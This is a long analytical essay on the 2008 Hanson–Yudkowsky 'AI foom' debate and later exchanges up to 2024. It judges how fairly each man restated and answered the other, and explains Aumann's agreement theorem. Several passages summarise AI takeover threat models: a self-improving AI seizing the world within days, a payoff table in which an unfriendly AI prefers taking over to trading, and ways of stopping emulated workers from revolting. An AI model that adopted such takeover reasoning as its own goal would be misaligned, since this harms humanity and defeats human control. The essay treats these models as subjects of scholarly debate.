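These tests fit a blog debate imperfectly. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett had in mind someone who is responding to a conference talk or reviewing a book and gets one chance to be fair. Hanson and Yudkowsky could correct a bad summary the next day. Caplan also warned, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, that his test works less well for "highly idiosyncratic views". That describes Yudkowsky's position in 2008, since nobody could have found five random academics who held it. Yudkowsky was the only available judge of a summary of his position and could reject any attempt, so it is also fair to ask whether he had given Hanson a clear statement to summarize.

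### Restating the other's case

Hanson tried to restate his opponent's case more often than Yudkowsky did. In June he took Yudkowsky to be saying that changes to the optimizer itself matter most, and Yudkowsky felt "a bit overinterpreted". When Yudkowsky explained himself again on 21 November, Hanson accepted the correction in a comment and agreed that the force of an innovation depends on much more than whether it changes the optimizer.

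Hanson's most careful attempt to state Yudkowsky's argument came in "AI Go Foom". He had asked Yudkowsky to set out his case, and when that "didn't prod a response", he wrote it himself in three short paragraphs. In Hanson's version, the argument starts from the fact that a machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, which people can't do with their brains. It then holds that a mind working to improve itself can probably continue indefinitely, slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. Since whatever grows fastest eventually wins, on this argument, one computer could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world within days. Hanson asked whether this was close enough to deserve a response and, if it wasn't, asked Yudkowsky to suggest something closer.

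Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument followed Rapoport's first rule almost exactly. Yudkowsky neither accepted nor rejected the summary. He replied with a hurried version of his "flatline or blow up" argument, in which the outcome depends on whether the AI is above a threshold. Hanson's version had no threshold, so it implied that even a dumb machine would eventually take off, whereas Yudkowsky expected weak self-improvers to stall, as EURISKO had. Hanson had understood the general idea but missed something important, which the exchange brought out.

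Hanson's December summaries were worse. On 9 December he published "Two Visions of Heritage", and Yudkowsky replied that it did not represent his views "even poorly". The next day, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of about twenty orders of magnitude in a week, or a doubling about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky corrected the figure to between two and six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, following some years of build-up. Hanson had been arguing against growth at least a hundred trillion times greater than Yudkowsky had in mind for that stage.

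This was a serious misreading by someone who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky for two years. But Yudkowsky avoided numbers on principle, so a critic who wanted one had to guess. Yudkowsky published his list of bare positions on 11 December, the day after the correction and a month into the debate. If he had posted it in mid-November, Hanson would have had much less excuse for either mistake.

Yudkowsky did not offer Hanson a comparable summary for approval in November. The nearest thing was "Surprised by Brains", a dialogue of 23 November between two imaginary beings who have watched all of history up to the first humans. The Believer thinks these talking apes may soon outdo natural selection. The Skeptic makes several of Hanson's points, such as that nothing like this has happened before, that returns diminish, and that the law of comparative advantage will keep humans trading with chimpanzees.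 The dialogue is an unfair restatement of Hanson's views because every reader knows the Skeptic turned out to be wrong. It is a useful reminder that sensible-sounding doubts have failed before, but it can't show that they fail for AI.

Yudkowsky did much better in answering Hanson about Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. Hanson had imagined a company, UberTool, that grows by improving its own tools, and on 13 November he presented Engelbart as the closest real case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson asked why a small AI team should succeed where Engelbart's had failed.

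Yudkowsky said his initial reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" On 20 November he still called the comparison flabbergasting. He then started reading Engelbart's 1962 proposal, and on 26 November he wrote that he now understood Hanson's position much better. Engelbart had wanted computers to make their users smarter, and a tool that did that might well be an UberTool.

Yudkowsky first made Hanson's example stronger than it had initially looked to him, then answered it. He argued that if Engelbart expected his tools to make writers 20% more productive, but typing matters only a tenth as much to good writing as he supposed, the real gain is 2%, because the hard work happens in parts of the brain that software can't reach. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall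 progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of one paper, and he took thirteen days to reach this answer, but it is still his best single response to Hanson.

### Meeting the strongest objection

Hanson's strongest objection was that useful ideas spread to others. He put it most clearly in a comment on "Surprised by Brains", where he argued that early humans kept their advantage over chimpanzees because better brains could hardly spread to other species. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, so whoever has one first gains only a limited lead. He asked what would stop this from continuing.

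Yudkowsky said the answer seemed "entirely obvious" to him. He argued that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, a human could not install a better cortex or faster neurons. That explains why people might fall behind machines as a group, but not why one machine would pull ahead of the others, which was the point in dispute. Hanson noticed this and asked again why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would not trade with them.

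Yudkowsky gave a better answer on 27 November, in a comment he called a "quickie preview". He wrote that AI projects differ so much in design that one can rarely use another's work, and that even ordinary AI programs of the time shared very little of what they had learned. He added that insights would matter more in AI than in nanotechnology and would open larger gaps between projects. He returned to the subject in December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". The November comment also included a fallback scenario, in which several AIs trade improvements, take off together and "eat the biosphere". This would be just as bad for humanity, but Hanson would be right that growth need not be confined to one project.

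On 29 November, Yudkowsky offered a small table of payoffs for trade and takeover. An unfriendly AI with a decisive lead gets 10 units of what it wants by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 units by taking over the universe. He asked whether Hanson agreed that such an AI, if it alone had nanotechnology, would choose to take over. Yudkowsky invented the numbers and assumed the decisive lead, but the question was a fair one to ask Hanson, who relied on trade to keep the peace.

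Hanson's reply avoided the question. He wrote that if "unfriendly" means an AI that sees itself in a total war, then of course it would fight, but that Yudkowsky had not defined the word. The first point is true by definition, and Yudkowsky had in fact explained his usage thirteen days earlier. In comments on another of Hanson's posts, he said that the word refers to an AI's ultimate values and final behaviour. An AI could have bad values and no view about war, and Hanson never said what he would expect that AI to do with its lead.

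One can also avoid an objection by explaining why someone would believe it. On 26 November Hanson summarized psychological research showing that people think more abstractly, and more confidently, about distant things than about near ones. He suggested that this primes us to see history as heading towards a final conflict with an alien "them". He granted that a biased belief can still be true, but three days later he used the same passage against his opponents. Yudkowsky objected that a bias in favour of one picture of the future is no evidence for the opposite picture. He was right, and Hanson's own list of points they agreed on included this principle.

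Yudkowsky took a shortcut of his own by referring people to his earlier posts. After he said Douglas Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's reasons for the project and should at least say what was wrong with them. On this point, Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his old essays. Those essays may have contained the argument, but Hanson had asked him to make it in the debate.

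Hanson also needed to answer the objection that growth economists had never studied minds that improve. He was unusually frank about how likely his series of growth rates was to break down, but he mostly responded to this objection by saying that the economists' concepts had been tested for a long time, which did not answer it.

### Conceding points and correcting errors

The quickest correction in the debate came on 16 November, after Hanson published "Friendliness Factors", a list of things that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead, such as how few crucial choices a design depends on and how easily rivals learn of each other's progress. He used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that a very powerful mind can still be friendly, and that the post suggested "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson answered, "yes,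 sorry—I've just reworded that sentence."

With that settled, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more, many of which Hanson added. The printed list includes antitrust action and deals to share the winnings, which closely resemble two of Yudkowsky's suggestions. Rewording the sentence was easy for Hanson, but to extend the list he had to treat his critic as a source of ideas. The one suggestion he said he did not understand was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Yudkowsky had just said that this was one of the few factors that got most of his attention, so by the fifth day both men could see where they differed.

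When they met in Oxford, Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the known curves of past growth. Yudkowsky wrote on 18 November that this had surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his view of optimization should yield quantitative predictions. He defended qualitative forecasting as the right method for unprecedented events. He admitted that this defence was to some extent "produced after the conclusion", but he kept the method.

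Yudkowsky's clearest retraction concerned economists and the origin of discoveries. He had asked readers to tell him if he was being unfair, and when Hanson and a commenter called Jon2 did so, he wrote "I retract my words. Reading now". The post, dated 24 November, has a note pointing readers to the correction. In it he also conceded a point about farming. Twelve days earlier he had thought farming too small an event to belong with the origin of human brains, but he now called it a watershed because it had led to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject.

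Three days later Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He said he was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually, without ever giving a country or company a sudden advantage. Even with perfect control over matter, he reasoned, people would still have to design and debug everything they made. This was close to Hanson's view of technology in general, and it left Yudkowsky to defend AI as a special case.

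Hanson made his most substantial concession on 29 November, about his own subject, brain emulation. He granted that if one group made the final breakthrough when running an emulation already cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth. If that group believed it was at war, it might turn its lead into overwhelming military power. Shulman had been arguing for something like this all week. Hanson still thought this was the wrong behavior to expect from people, but he no longer treated the idea as absurd.

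### Finding what the dispute turned on

Hanson said early on what his case depended on. In "Friendliness Factors" he wrote that the gains from farming and industry had spread so widely mainly because information had become leakier, and that this boded well for the future. An opponent could therefore remove his main reason for expecting shared growth by showing that AI projects would not leak, or that the leaks would be useless to rivals.

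Hanson found it much harder to get the same from Yudkowsky. Between 18 and 29 November he asked for the central argument at least six times, with growing impatience. On 21 November he proposed that they pause until Yudkowsky felt ready. On 27 November he wrote that Yudkowsky at last seemed to be getting to the heart of it, and asked whether there were "yet more layers to this onion".

Yudkowsky went slowly because he liked to work through a subject in order, settling each disagreement before moving on. He thought Hanson's habit of starting from the conclusion and working backwards encouraged people to invent reasons for what they already believed. Hanson replied that most of what people say doesn't matter for their main point, so hearing the main point first saves time. Yudkowsky's order may suit a textbook, but in a debate of a few weeks it meant Hanson spent much of November on the history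 of life, most of which he did not dispute. When Yudkowsky posted "The First World Takeover", about the first replicating molecules, Hanson commented that he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky really thought they disagreed about anything important in it.

When Hanson asked about the onion, Yudkowsky answered that it takes two people to make a disagreement, and that he did not know what the heart of his argument was from Hanson's perspective. This is usually a good reply, because an argument needs defending where the other person doubts it. It is less convincing here because four days earlier Hanson had told him that the spread of innovations was "the key point", and had put it as a question.

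Two days later Yudkowsky did identify the issue, and did it well, by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody can take over even if everyone keeps secrets. In a fairly steep one, a secretive leader will pull ahead, but competitors who share their work will stay roughly level. In one with cliffs, a single further discovery will give somebody the option of taking over, even if everyone shares. Hanson had warned that treating a technology as a war can start one. Yudkowsky replied that this holds only in the fairly steep landscape, where the outcome depends on whether people share. He put nanotechnology in that category and AI in the one with cliffs.

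This was more useful than either man's earlier statements because it separated a claim about technology from a claim about how people will behave, and made clear exactly what Hanson had to deny. The next day Yudkowsky added that a "winner-take-all" technology is one that gives somebody the option of taking over, whether or not they use it or hurt anyone. Hanson thought the clarification was overdue, and complained that long daily posts were a bad way to find out what people mean.

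James Miller then suggested that they were partly talking about different periods. On his reading, Hanson was saying that no group would dominate soon after the first emulations, while Yudkowsky was describing the moment when minds begin to improve themselves rapidly. Both could be right if many years separate the two periods.

By 7 December, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson was asking what Yudkowsky knew that others did not. The question was natural for someone who deferred to experts, since if Yudkowsky was right, nearly everyone who worked on AI or economic growth had missed something large. But it moved the discussion away from the cliffs and towards Yudkowsky's credentials, just when he had said plainly where he thought they were.

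### Results

| Test | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the other's view | Tried often and asked for approval, but was far off in December | Very good on Engelbart, otherwise tried little |
| Answering the strongest objection | Partly: avoided the question about an AI with a decisive lead | Partly: explained why AI projects might not share, at first only in outline |
| Conceding points | Extended his list; admitted that an emulation project could gain a dangerous lead | Gave ground on farming and nanotechnology |
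| Correcting errors | Fast on 16 November, but misread the same word again on 29 November | Very good on growth economics |
| Saying what the dispute turns on | Early and clear | Late, then precise |
| Objection left unanswered | Why the chance of a sudden takeover is below 1%, and not just low | How he could know that the returns to self-improvement are high enough |

Hanson has a modest lead on these tests for November, mainly because he kept trying to find out what he was arguing against, but he lost much of that lead in December. Yudkowsky was slower to state his case but better at reading what Hanson pointed him to. His two best replies, on Engelbart and on the three landscapes, are at least as good as anything Hanson wrote in answer to him. Both men engaged substantially with each other's arguments, but each left a central gap in his own case.

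### How they treated other critics

Hanson's worst replies were to Carl Shulman. In the comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Shulman argued that ordinary self-interest would not protect people whose labour was worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. Hanson took him to mean that a leading power would find it worthwhile to kill everyone else. He wrote that Shulman's comments "sound like crazy paranoid rants", compared him to Dr. Strangelove, and asked whether any social scientist found the claims remotely plausible. Miller, an economist, answered "Yes." Shulman explained that he expected a leading group mostly to disarm others and to kill only where it had to. Hanson responded with a parody of wartime propaganda, which Shulman called a "ludicrous caricature".

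The dispute continued in the comments under Shulman's guest post. Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion", and Shulman replied that he knew the economics very well. When Yudkowsky joined in on Shulman's side, Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. Hanson later made a real argument, that a firm using its own emulations gives up the rent it could have charged others for them, so they aren't as cheap to the firm as they look. He then complained that he could not win "a word war of attrition" and challenged Shulman to write a short summary for him to answer.

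Yet this quarrel led to one of Hanson's most detailed replies. On 24 November he thanked Shulman for engaging thoughtfully with his scenario. Shulman had asked why millions of emulated workers would not resist being switched off by their owners, and Hanson listed six ways to prevent a revolt, from hardware that disables a worker's body to choosing workers who had never rebelled in simulated tests. Shulman pointed out that a government could use such methods too, and asked how likely a secret state project with a six-month lead was to take control of the world. He could not see why the probability should be under 1%. Hanson gave no figure. He said that the methods were nowhere near enough for world domination and that Shulman would have to explain his model. Shulman answered that this would take several posts.

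Yudkowsky was more polite to Shulman, who agreed with him. His record with the commenters is mixed. He read the economics papers, though he thanked nobody for them. But he attributed claims to Tim Tyler that Tyler disowned, so he failed the first test of answering a critic, which is to represent the critic's view accurately. Tyler was a reader and had no column of his own in which to reply.

### How such scores go wrong

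How polite Hanson and Yudkowsky were is a poor guide to how well they engaged with their critics. Hanson's apology of 16 November was courteous but settled almost nothing, and he gave a careful answer two days after being rude to Shulman. The post Yudkowsky wrote after studying Engelbart shows that his incredulity about the mouse was not the contempt it resembles.

Counting posts or pages is also a poor way to judge the replies, because it favours whoever had more time to write. Yudkowsky explained much more about why growth would be local in a short comment on 27 November than in the thousands of words he published between 19 and 25 November. Hanson exposed his position to attack more with one sentence about leaky information than with his whole list of hammer properties.

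Readers who already favour one side can also choose the exchanges that support it. Someone who favours Hanson can cite his apology of 16 November and Yudkowsky's reply of 25 November, which answered a serious question with a list of titles. Someone who favours Yudkowsky can cite his retraction of 24 November and Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude. Both selections are accurate but misleading. It would be better to set the tests in advance, take every exchange in which one man asked the other a direct question, and have two readers with different sympathies score them separately. No one has reported doing this, so the table above is less reliable than it looks.

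Hanson and Yudkowsky's book also biases the record by leaving out most comments from other people. The note from Jon2 is a rare exception. Cameron's question about whether Hanson was "talking about self replicating machines" or Tamagotchi appears only because Yudkowsky quoted it in order to agree. Hanson was answering many commenters under that post, and he opened one reply with "All", but in the book he seems to be losing his temper with three people. Several of the remaining comments begin or end with an ellipsis, which suggests that the editors trimmed them. An answer missing from the book may therefore be on the original page, so any charge that either man ignored a critic needs to be checked there.

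### A friendly critic

Hanson was an unusually sympathetic opponent, and this is the greatest limit on any verdict. In "Setting the Stage", he listed premises he already accepted, from the scale of the risk to the need for work on friendliness. Most AI researchers who rejected Yudkowsky's ideas in 2008 would have disputed at least one of those premises, but Yudkowsky never had to defend them in this debate.

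Hanson did speak for such people indirectly. He accepted their timescales, and from his own years in AI he expected improvements to mind design to be "very hard" to find. But he argued mainly from economics and asked few of the questions a working researcher would have asked, such as what the self-improving program would look like and how it would test whether a change to its own reasoning was an improvement. A researcher might also have asked why the skill of writing AI theory should come as a single ability with a threshold, when existing programs were good at one narrow task and useless at the next. Yudkowsky may have had good answers, but Hanson seldom pressed him for them.

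Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that it is best to ignore the many people who say silly things about the subject, which also kept other critics out. This is sensible for someone who can tell silly critics from serious ones, but someone who judges this badly will never find out, because he has stopped listening to the people who could tell him. Yudkowsky could not dismiss Hanson this way, because Hanson took the subject seriously, was his co-blogger, and had argued with him about it in person. Yudkowsky's patience with him is therefore weak evidence of how he would have treated a stranger who thought the whole topic was nonsense.

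Yudkowsky's treatment of AI researchers who weren't there to reply is less encouraging. He admired Lenat's program EURISKO, and he excused Engelbart's mistakes as those of the AI field at the time. But he dismissed Lenat's later career in half a sentence, and he called the people running projects to build general AI "meddling dabblers" who would destroy the world if they succeeded. Hanson objected only on Lenat's behalf.

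## Whether lasting disagreement shows that they did not listen

Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed at the end of 2008 and when they debated on stage in June 2011. Yudkowsky told the audience that their disagreement was "really quite embarrassing". He had reason to be embarrassed, since both men accepted an argument that two honest, rational people should never knowingly disagree about a matter of fact. If the argument is right and applies to them, at least one of them failed to take in what the other knew.

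### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability if their estimates are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone would assign before receiving any private evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

A small example of Aumann's, recast here with cards, shows why the endless chain matters. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's estimate is 1/2, and Ben's is 1/3 because he has ruled out only the 4. Each can work out the other's estimate. But Ben thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ann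 would not know whether he had seen the 4, so he can't be sure that she knows his estimate. They can therefore know each other's estimates and still differ.

The difference disappears once they share their probabilities. When Ben announces 1/3, Ann learns that the card is not the 4. If it were the 3, she would now lower her probability to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben learns that the card is the 1 or the 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

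The proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Ann's evidence may vary across this set, but her estimate is the same throughout, so it must equal the probability of the event across the whole set. The same is true of Ben's estimate. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so their estimates are equal.

Two people can need several rounds of exchanging estimates to reach agreement. In another of Aumann's examples, they each privately toss a coin of unknown bias, and one estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss while the other estimates 1/3. The 2/3 could come from a single toss that landed heads, or from four tosses with three heads. Neither person can tell from the other's estimate how much evidence it is based on, so each may at first lean towards his own. Aumann showed that if they keep exchanging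 revised estimates, they will reach the same figure.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a common prior. Aumann noted that people who respect each other do "disagree heartily", which might be evidence that their priors differ. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

### Hanson's case against disagreement

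Hanson had worked on this subject for years. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argued that Aumann's result survives when people are only nearly certain of each other's opinions, or have many biases but also a "rational core" that can correct for them. They reasoned that someone who wants the truth should realize that he may be wrong and that others may know things he doesn't. If two witnesses glimpse a speeding car, neither has a good reason to favour her own report just because it is hers. If one is nearsighted, both should give her report less weight.

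They also described a practical sign of trouble, when one person can publicly predict which way the other will next disagree. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, had shown that rational people with common priors cannot do this. In late 2008, anybody reading the blog could predict that Hanson's next opinion on a local foom would be more sceptical than Yudkowsky's last one. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considered people who try to reason ideally but lack the computing power. He showed that if their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about the size of the average error. He took this to suggest that such disputes do not really come from different information about the world.

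In a 2004 paper, Cowen and Hanson suspected that most disputes arise because each person thinks he reasons better than others. They cited a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticize such self-flattery in others while relying on it themselves, and Cowen and Hanson called this double standard "dishonest", though they did not mean that people lie. They also reported that people who learned the theory went on disagreeing as often as before, as Hanson himself did four years later. They thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on the paper.

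One can avoid this conclusion by holding that rational people may start from different priors. That seems to fit this debate, since Hanson compared AI to farming and industry while Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of human intelligence. Cowen and Hanson answered this objection by asking where the different priors came from. If Hanson thinks like an economist because of his training and Yudkowsky thinks otherwise because of his, each needs some reason to believe that his own history was the better guide. This is a good question, but it doesn't show that no such reason can exist.

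### What happens when trust is incomplete

Yudkowsky agreed that two rationalists should not have common knowledge of a disagreement "unless something is very wrong". In "The Mechanics of Disagreement" (10 December 2008), he used the example of a coin to explain what might be wrong.

Suppose Ann and Ben have different evidence about whether a fair coin came up heads. Ann says 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A fair coin starts at even odds, so her evidence must favour heads by 4 to 1. Ben takes full account of this and replies 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. To move from 4:1 to 1:3, he must have evidence of his own that favours tails by 12 to 1, because 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. If Ann trusts him too, and their evidence is independent, she should now say 25%, even if he never tells her what he saw.

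Suppose Ben doesn't fully trust Ann. Her arguments seemed to her to be worth 40:1, but she reduced this to 4:1 to allow for her own irrationality. Ben thinks she should have reduced it further, so he counts it as 2:1. His 25% then implies that his own evidence favors tails by only 6 to 1. If Ann guesses what he has done and thinks it unjustified, she combines her 4:1 with his 1:6 and gets odds of 4:6, or 40%.

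| How Ben treats Ann's 4:1 for heads | Evidence for tails behind Ben's 25% | Ann's new estimate if she stands by 4:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it fully | 12:1 | 25% |
| Counts it as 2:1 | 6:1 | 40% |
| Ignores it | 3:1 | 57% |

Yudkowsky mistakenly gave 57% for the case in which Ben counts Ann's evidence as 2:1. As the table shows, that figure is correct only if Ben ignores her completely. The mistake doesn't affect his point that Ann and Ben can each listen, revise their estimates and still disagree. By then they are arguing about how reliable Ann is rather than about the coin. She can partly judge her own reliability by introspection, but she also has a motive to exaggerate it. Yudkowsky thought such arguments trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

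He also listed three grounds people give for continuing to disagree: the other person is clearly making flawed arguments, ignoring mine, or trusting himself too much. Yudkowsky warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson objected that if Ann knows Ben would disagree with her only when one of these conditions clearly holds, she can infer from his continued disagreement that one does, and she should back down. To keep disagreeing, she has to believe that Ben does not assume the same about her.

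### Argument or diagnosis?

Yudkowsky had begun this line of thought on 6 December with "Is That Your True Rejection?", where he argued that the reason people give for rejecting an idea is often not what made them reject it. People told him to come back when he had a PhD, but he doubted that a PhD would change their minds. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, had spent six years working out the technical details and earned a doctorate for that work, and Yudkowsky had not heard of any critics who changed their minds as a result. He suggested that lasting disputes between rationalists have sources that are hard to communicate or expose, such as unusual technical knowledge or pride. He wanted disputants to ask each other about intuitions and professional habits, and to let each other consider the more embarrassing possibilities privately.

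Hanson answered that there need not be one true objection, since many factors can contribute to an estimate. These could reasonably include whether people with PhDs had reviewed Yudkowsky's claims and what they thought. This was a sound reply, because a missing credential can shift someone's opinion a little even if supplying it would not reverse that opinion.

Two days later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less, and that Hanson never asked what would happen if someone opened a box and made the mind inside faster or better designed. Hanson could check this diagnosis against his own work, and he replied that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster emulations, that his growth model included learning by doing, and that any model for forecasting world trends must leave out detail.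 He also corrected a doubling time that Yudkowsky had misreported, and Yudkowsky said he would change the text.

In the same post, Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson objected to untested abstractions in general or only to Yudkowsky's. He compared his own model of chip engineers who run on their own chips with a growth model Hanson had published, and thought his own was at least as well constrained by experience. Hanson answered that specialists in economic growth could judge this, but most readers could not. Yudkowsky suggested asking James Miller, and Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones, since that might have biased Jones. Looking for a referee was a more promising response to the deadlock than anything in the theory of disagreement.

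The diagnoses were least useful when they concerned motives. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's image of a friendly AI as "a God to rule us all" was probably "emotional fuel" for the disagreement, though he added that others might suspect him of emotional bias too. Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky's scenario was flattering to "Einstein wannabes". Neither remark, even if true, would help anyone estimate the chance of a foom.

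Yet Hanson made that remark in "Wrapping Up", which also contains his clearest statement of the issue. He suspected that the whole dispute depended on how powerful architecture is and how quickly someone could find new insights into it. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough for a foom. The argument about AI thus continued alongside the posts on disagreement, but those posts took up much of December, when this question needed an answer.

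### The live debate of 2011

Yudkowsky offered an answer on 29 June 2011, when he and Hanson debated for about ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to their book, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

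Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality were still missing, and probably not as many as a hundred. He made this estimate after looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and admitted that it was largely intuition. He also argued that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because the human genome has only about thirty thousand genes for the entire body. But a small genome limits only the inherited design, and Hanson claimed that a mind's power comes mostly from what it accumulates afterwards. Hanson compared intelligence to New York City, which is good because of thousands of small things, while Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, which has a design and a function.

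Hanson's weakest answers were about chimpanzees. He suggested that they contribute little to human society mainly because they refuse to take orders, and when Yudkowsky asked whether tame ones would make good scientists, he said that some laboratory jobs need little intelligence. Yudkowsky, as in 2008, had the most trouble explaining why one AI project would pull ahead of the others. He kept returning to the speed of computer chips, but Hanson pointed out in his summary a few days later that every project would share that advantage.

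Both men gave some ground:

- Hanson repeated his concession of 2008 that the first team to emulate a brain could gain a dangerous lead if computing was already cheap. He added that the jump would be sudden, because an almost accurate emulation is useless while an accurate one works as well as a person, but he thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point.
- Hanson also agreed that a faster jump in ability is more likely to be local, if all other speeds stay the same.
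- Yudkowsky conceded that a firm whose emulations ran 10% faster would not in practice take the whole market, "but only because the market is inefficient".
- Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to improve by small steps after its first rounds of self-improvement, much as Hanson thought all technology did.

None of this changed either man's conclusion. Hanson said, as he had in 2008, that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should work on it.

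The audience voted before and after, and Hanson reported that the result went from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in his own. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson seven, so Hanson "won" with fewer supporters than he had at the start. His share of those who took a side rose from 47% to 51%. The totals don't show whether anyone switched sides or people only became undecided. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific", and Hanson said it was probably not much evidence about him, because contrarians usually win such contests. He had also gained against Bryan Caplan, where the vote went from 42–10 against him to 25–20.

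Such votes measure how a particular audience reacted to one evening's performance. They are poor evidence of who was right about AI, and they don't measure whether the speakers listened, since a speaker can win votes by gracefully ignoring a difficult question. Committed votes fell from 85 to 65, so many listeners seem to have become less sure after hearing two informed people disagree. Hanson told them, "You should be undecided," which is also what the theory of disagreement recommends.

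### From 2012 to 2024

Years after the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky still could not describe Hanson's view in terms Hanson accepted. In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained that for Hanson "the one true analogy" was to the industrial and farming revolutions, and that he had never been able to persuade Hanson otherwise. Hanson replied in February 2013 that this was not his position, and that he had only meant forecasters should prefer tested concepts.

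In 2014 Hanson read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of very advanced AI, and found the same premise that had troubled him in Yudkowsky's work. Only two of the few dozen reviews he had read mentioned the problem. He wrote that this made it seem as if he was the one who had failed to understand, and he described his difficulty again in the hope that someone could explain. Someone who takes disagreement seriously should respond this way, but he was still asking for the explanation he had wanted in 2008.

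Hanson's objection also changed little. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, a post on Less Wrong, quotes him as doubting that there is a "lumpy conceptual essence" to being better at things. The writer observed that Hanson treated this essence as Yudkowsky's assumption, while Yudkowsky claimed to derive it from general principles. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson again argued that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, and he put human-level AI at least a century away.

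In 2024 the podcaster Liron Shapira debated Hanson for two hours in what he wanted to be the authoritative sequel to the 2008 exchange. To prepare, he read nearly everything Hanson had written on AI doom and rehearsed by playing Hanson's side, a version of Caplan's ideological Turing test. He said afterwards that he still had not been able to fully anticipate Hanson's answers. Some viewers complained that the debate was more like an interview.

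Shapira did find out where he and Hanson differed. Hanson judged progress in AI by how much human work it had replaced, so he thought human-level AI might take a century. Shapira looked at how many fields AI had entered and how well it performed in each. Hanson also thought the spread of innovations mattered even more than the rate at which people produce them. Shapira replied in his later analysis that ideas would spread almost instantly within a single giant AI. The reply is a clever use of Hanson's own theory, but it assumes that one AI has already become larger than everything around it, which is what Hanson doubts. Neither man changed his mind, and Shapira had not expected that. He wanted both sides to agree on what they would need to be convinced of.

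### How much the failure to converge counts

Shapira's preparation is good evidence that someone can work hard to understand Hanson and still disagree with him. Lasting disagreement is also very common. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) found that people who see the same evidence can draw opposite conclusions, and that their disagreements persist even when they are common knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of careful listeners and 99% of careless ones still disagree at the end of disputes like this. Lasting disagreement would then raise the odds that someone was careless by only about 4%. The five tests of how each man answered the other are much more informative, because careful and careless listeners differ far more on them.

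The failure to agree also doesn't show who was at fault. Aumann's theorem applies equally to both people, and Ann and Ben would keep disagreeing whether Ann was overconfident or Ben was too suspicious of her.

A better complaint is that neither man followed the theory's procedure of exchanging estimates and repeatedly revising them. Hanson gave a figure of less than 1% in November 2008, but in 2011 he spoke only of a small chance. Yudkowsky did not give a figure in reply, so nobody can tell whether three years of argument moved them closer. Hanson has less excuse, because he had written that most disagreement reflects an unfair preference for one's own judgement.

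But Hanson could say that he was deferring to thousands of growth economists and AI researchers, not just relying on his own judgment. Yudkowsky disagreed with most of them as well as with Hanson, so on the theory both men accepted, he needed a stronger reason to keep his view. His point that economists had only studied humans is a reason to discount their confidence about self-improving machines, but it gives no comparable reason to trust his own.

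## What an informed observer should have believed in December 2008

To judge the two positions as they stood in December 2008, we have to leave out everything that came later, including the better arguments both men made in 2011 and 2013. The informed observer in this section is someone who had read the posts and comments, followed AI in the scientific press and felt no loyalty to either man. She could collect the evidence then available, split Yudkowsky's claim into parts, choose a starting probability, and ask how far the arguments should move it.

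### AI in 2008

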